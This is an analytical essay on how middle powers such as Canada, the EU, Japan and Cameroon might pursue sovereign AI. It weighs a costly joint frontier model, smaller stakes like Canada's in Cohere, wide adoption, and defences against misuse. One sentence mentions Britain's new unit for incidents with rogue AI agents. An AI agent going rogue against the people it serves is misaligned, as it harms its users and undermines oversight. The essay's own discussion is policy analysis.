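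Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Leicht's whole project would cost about as much as these four companies spend in eight months. Over four years, that is $125 billion a year, less than Meta alone plans to spend in 2026. Only the project's chips and data centres are directly comparable with the companies' spending, and they would cost about $70–75 billion a year, a tenth of the four companies' total. That might be enough because the project would not have billions of users to serve.

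Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely members. Their combined GDP is more than $23 trillion, and the project would take about half a percent of it. They could afford that but would struggle to agree on it. Brookings points out that all 27 EU members have to approve the EU's long-term budget. The EU's gigafactory programme has at most 10 billion euros of public money.

### Chips, talent, command and time

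The EU has invited bids for seven gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each. Even if it builds all seven, they will hold less than a quarter of the chips Leicht thinks the project needs. The US government could also block the sale of more chips. Leicht doubts that an administration that restricted Fable 5 would readily let its allies buy the means to build their own version.

Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to stop supplying lithography machines and chipmaking materials if Washington cuts off its chips. Asking the United States to keep supplying chips is a smaller demand than asking it to give up the race, and Nvidia, which wants many customers, might lobby for it. But the threat works best while Americans expect the project to fail, because success would give Washington more reason to cut off the supply.

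guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, would use the same leverage to demand guaranteed access to American models, and build one only if that failed. Both plans need much the same coalition, and Washington could defeat either by buying off members one at a time, but bargaining for access costs far less to try. The weakness is timing. If the bargaining took two years and failed, the United States would have had two years to reduce its dependence on the coalition's machines, and the coalition would still need that leverage to get chips.

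Talent may be easier to find. Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This count includes a French researcher who has spent ten years in California, so it covers people the coalition might recruit as well as those it already has. Leicht would hire about 3,000 technical staff at more than $3 million a year each, mostly from frontier developers, because these hires would bring their employers' methods with them. Those companies increasingly limit what each employee can see, so it will get harder to acquire their methods by hiring their staff. The project would also need AI agents to write its code, and the best ones are American. Anthropic has already limited the use of its most advanced models for developing other frontier models.

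Leicht proposes running the project like a private company. A senior politician from each member country would deal with that country's government but have no say over technical work. Members would commit most of their money and computing power in advance, to make leaving hard. The project might move fast, but governments would be spending $500 billion on something they would find hard to slow down.

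If everything went well, the project might release a frontier model about two years after its launch. Leicht estimates this would help for about three months, after which the members would need to keep paying to keep up with the frontier. Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen, but thinks a cheaper version would be pointless as protection. Allies can buy the best US models as long as the US sells them, and a model that trails the frontier won't protect them if it stops.

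### Canada's smaller bet

Canada's plan is far more modest. In October 2026 its prime minister, Mark Carney, announced that the government would invest up to C$1.6 billion (about US$1.1 billion) in Cohere, which agreed in April to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha. The money will come in stages. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* reports that Cohere promised in return to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada, keep its headquarters there and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure by 2030. At Leicht's prices, that C$1.7 billion would buy about 12,000 chips, compared with 3 million.

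The investment was part of a C$7 billion funding round that valued Cohere at C$35.7 billion, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026). At that valuation, the full C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.5 percent of the company. BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake* quotes Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, as saying the deal gives Canadians "a seat at the table". It may give them a say in Cohere, but a 4.5 percent shareholder usually has little influence over a company's decisions. The deal is too recent to have measurable results.

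Part of ECFR's club is also forming. Canada is joining EuroHPC, the body through which European countries share supercomputers (The Brussels Times, *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG*). Trump called the idea of a closer union between Canada and the EU "a hostile act" (The Standard, *From minerals to AI, EU and Canada to forge new alliance*, 2026), so even modest pooling can annoy Washington.

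### Another racer or a stronger voice?

Supporters of a joint model expect it to give its members more influence over safety. Abecassis and colleagues think that a developer known for care and openness would attract researchers who dislike the present race, and that rivals might have to become more careful or lose staff. Members would also have engineers who knew from experience what an inspector should look at. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that an adviser at a June 2026 meeting of AI policy specialists in Ottawa said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause. The adviser thought a coalition could supply the leverage Canada lacks.

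However, a government that owns part of an AI developer, or counts on it for prestige, has a reason to oppose rules that would slow the developer down. France, for example, turned against strict EU rules when it had Mistral to protect. Canada's stake in Cohere is probably too small to matter much, but a $500 billion investment would be large enough.

The model by Roussel and colleagues is also discouraging, because in it the laggards furthest behind are the least willing to pause. The joint project would start far behind, and voters would be waiting for a return on their money. To get chips, it would also use up supply-chain leverage that could otherwise help its members ask for restraint.

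The members could reduce the danger by using their founding agreement to let outside inspectors in from the first day and to commit the project to any capability limit that the United States and China both accept. This promise would be easy to make while the project was still below the limit, but its owners might regret it once they reached the frontier. Without any such commitment, the project would probably become a third competitor in the race.

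### Using AI instead of building it

*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that a model near the frontier is good enough for most purposes, and that countries gain more by using it widely. Suppose the best model saves an office worker 10 hours a month and an older one saves 8. A country where 20 percent of workers use the best model saves an average of 2 hours a month per worker, while a country where 60 percent use the older one saves 4.8.

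RUSI proposes that Britain and Canada start a partnership and later admit other allies. The two countries would jointly fund military AI that is ready for use, buy AI for public services together, and exchange specialists. They would also agree on common standards and test products jointly, so that a supplier certified in one country could sell in both. Buying together would give them more bargaining power and might let them ask for better safety evidence.

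A country that relies on imported models could still lose access to them overnight, as most did in June. Leicht would guard against this with import deals with several suppliers and with home-built models for government and business that are somewhat below the frontier. A tax office, for example, could then keep working with a weaker model if it lost access to an imported one.

India's $1.25 billion national AI strategy supports partnerships with companies and Indian-made models, and aims to spread access beyond the big cities, according to Chatham House. That is less than a dollar per person. The models and chips such a programme pays for are easy to count, but only results, such as a rural clinic treating more patients because of them, would show that adoption is working, and these are harder to measure.

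A lack of skills, internet access or working institutions is often a bigger obstacle to using AI than a lack of money. Indonesia has more than 280 million people and a large digital economy, but Chatham House finds that gaps in skills and literacy limit its use of AI, and many people still lack internet access. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) notes that middle powers have working bureaucracies and economies for AI to transform, which the least developed states often lack.

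### Defence against misuse

A country needs protection even if it uses no AI itself, because criminals elsewhere will use it. In 2022, before AI agents could do much hacking, attackers encrypted or stole data from more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and demanded a ransom. The attack cost the country about 2.4 percent of its annual GDP, according to *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025).

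Britain's new £40 million unit for incidents with rogue agents is one response to this kind of threat. According to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), the government also promised to strengthen its own cyber defences and to consider legally requiring companies to report serious AI incidents. The unit is too new to judge, but a useful measure would be how quickly it can trace an attack and warn other possible victims.

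Biosecurity relies more on physical checks. Someone who learns from a model how to make a dangerous virus still has to obtain the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Britain published voluntary guidance on this in 2024. A criminal can look elsewhere for a supplier that does not check, so governments also need hospitals and laboratories that notice an unusual outbreak early. Early detection would also help against natural epidemics, so it is worth having even if nobody misuses AI in this way.

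Economic safeguards are harder to design. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that AI may shift income from workers to owners of capital, and from countries that use AI to countries that build it. Suppose a German firm has an employee who costs 50,000 euros a year, of which the state receives 18,000 in taxes and social contributions. If the firm replaces the employee with an American AI service that costs 10,000 euros a year, its profit rises by 40,000 euros, and a 25 percent tax on that brings in 10,000. The state is 8,000 euros worse off before it pays any unemployment benefit. It could tax profits more heavily, but firms might then move. If the employee finds another job, the state may come out ahead, so retraining can be a better safeguard than trying to save the old job.

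### Combining the approaches

Chatham House distinguishes four approaches to sovereign AI. A country can specialise in something that others need, align with a superpower, share costs with similar countries, or hedge by using several suppliers and building its own systems where independence matters most. Most governments will need more than one of these:

| Country | What it combines | What it still depends on |
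|---|---|---|
| Canada | Shares supercomputers and a developer with Europe, and hedges by backing a domestic company | American chips |
| Japan | Specialises in robotics and industrial AI, and hedges with Japanese-language models | American chips and cloud services |
| Netherlands | Specialises in chipmaking machines, and shares research and computing through the EU | American parts, software and AI models |

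Japan's robotics effort, Noetra, shows how the approaches can support one another. Brookings reports that 44 companies and organisations have invested in it. Noetra will train models for factories, transport and health care, where Japanese firms have data that American developers cannot easily copy. It still plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so specialising in robots does not free Japan from American export rules, but it does give Japan something to offer in return.

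Specialising is risky too, because nobody knows which niche will matter in the 2030s. A country can also lose a good position when a foreign company buys the firm that holds it. Chatham House calls Google's 2014 purchase of the London developer DeepMind, for about $500 million, a major strategic loss for Britain, and recommends that governments be able to block such sales.

Some of these options conflict with each other. Brookings points out that the draft American letter on Pax Silica never names China, so its objection to "duplicative initiatives" could also cover a joint effort among American allies. A country that has aligned with Washington may therefore have to ask what it is still allowed to share with others.

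### Does safety work cost capability?

The conflict over money is small. The annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, about £66 million, would pay for roughly 900 of the 3 million chips in Leicht's plan. Skilled people are scarcer, and an engineer who can test a frontier model could also help to build one.

Diplomatic influence is even scarcer. If the Dutch and Japanese governments threaten to withhold machines to get access to American models, they cannot easily use the same threat to demand safety tests. ECFR describes how Washington used its lead in technology to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. This supports part of Leicht's case against regulating American developers from abroad, because a country that wants a favour from Washington may have to drop a rule to get it. ECFR would have its proposed club start with development and leave regulation for later,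 since most of the likely members care more about innovation.

Canada seems to have made such a choice. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026), it has given up a comprehensive AI law in favour of domestic capacity, narrower laws and coalitions on particular issues. It has still supported safety by signing Norway and Finland's appeal for control of frontier models and by making its investment in Cohere conditional on the company's continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. A broad law might have put off investors, but signing an appeal and paying for a small institute did not stop Canada from raising money for Cohere.

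Safety expertise can improve access to models. Britain's institute got to test Mythos Preview early, presumably because Anthropic trusted its testers. That trust did not help once the White House intervened in September. Permission to test a model also does not allow British hospitals to use it.

Wiaterek and colleagues argue that M-PESA, the Kenyan service for sending money by phone, was widely adopted because it was secure and had reputable institutions behind it. Security was probably not the only reason, since many Kenyans had no bank nearby. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that M-PESA had lifted about 2 percent of Kenyan households out of poverty. Wiaterek and colleagues contrast such cases with the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated. They blame a neglect of local risks, though the fall of President Marcos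 and the Chernobyl accident, both in 1986, also counted against the plant.

Chatham House goes further and expects national AI programmes to fail without public trust. A survey it cites makes this less certain. Among Americans, 34 percent were excited about AI products, compared with 80 percent of Chinese respondents, yet American companies have adopted AI extensively. Firms may buy a tool the public dislikes if it saves them money. Trust probably matters more in hospitals and public services, where a single scandal can end a programme.

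Safety work therefore helps adoption most when it answers a buyer's question, such as whether a medical chatbot gives sound advice in Swahili. A demand that OpenAI train its next model more slowly does not help a clinic choose a chatbot. The demand may still be worth the diplomatic trouble if it lowers the risk of a catastrophe, but a government should not expect faster adoption in return.

### What a low-income state can afford

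Rich economies can pursue all three strategies at once. Germany, for example, can help pay for a joint model, subsidise AI in its factories and retrain workers who lose their jobs. Cameroon's GDP is about $50 billion, less than half the yearly cost of Leicht's project. Even matching Canada's investment in Cohere would take about 2 percent of Cameroon's GDP.

Leicht would let outside countries buy guaranteed access to the joint model without a full vote, but Cameroon could not pay much for that either. It might gain more from ECFR's proposal to share the results. Even if Cameroon never used the club's models, a third supplier would strengthen its bargaining position with American and Chinese companies.

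A poor state can adopt AI by renting a cheap open-weight model and starting where it already has working connections and trained staff, perhaps in a tax office or a central hospital. It can also buy jointly with its neighbours, since a supplier that ignores Cameroon may make an effort for ten countries that speak the same languages. A bad purchase is harder for a poor state to recover from than for Germany, so independent tests are worth proportionately more to it.

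Cyber defence is probably the best place to start, because attacks will come whether or not the state adopts AI. Low-income countries have only six computer emergency teams between them, but several countries could share one. Suppose five countries set up a team for $5 million a year, and Cameroon pays $1 million. An attack as damaging as Costa Rica's would cost Cameroon about $1.2 billion. Cameroon's government is less digital than Costa Rica's, so suppose the damage would be a tenth of that, or about $120 million. Cameroon's share would still pay for itself if the team made such an attack about one percentage point less likely each year.
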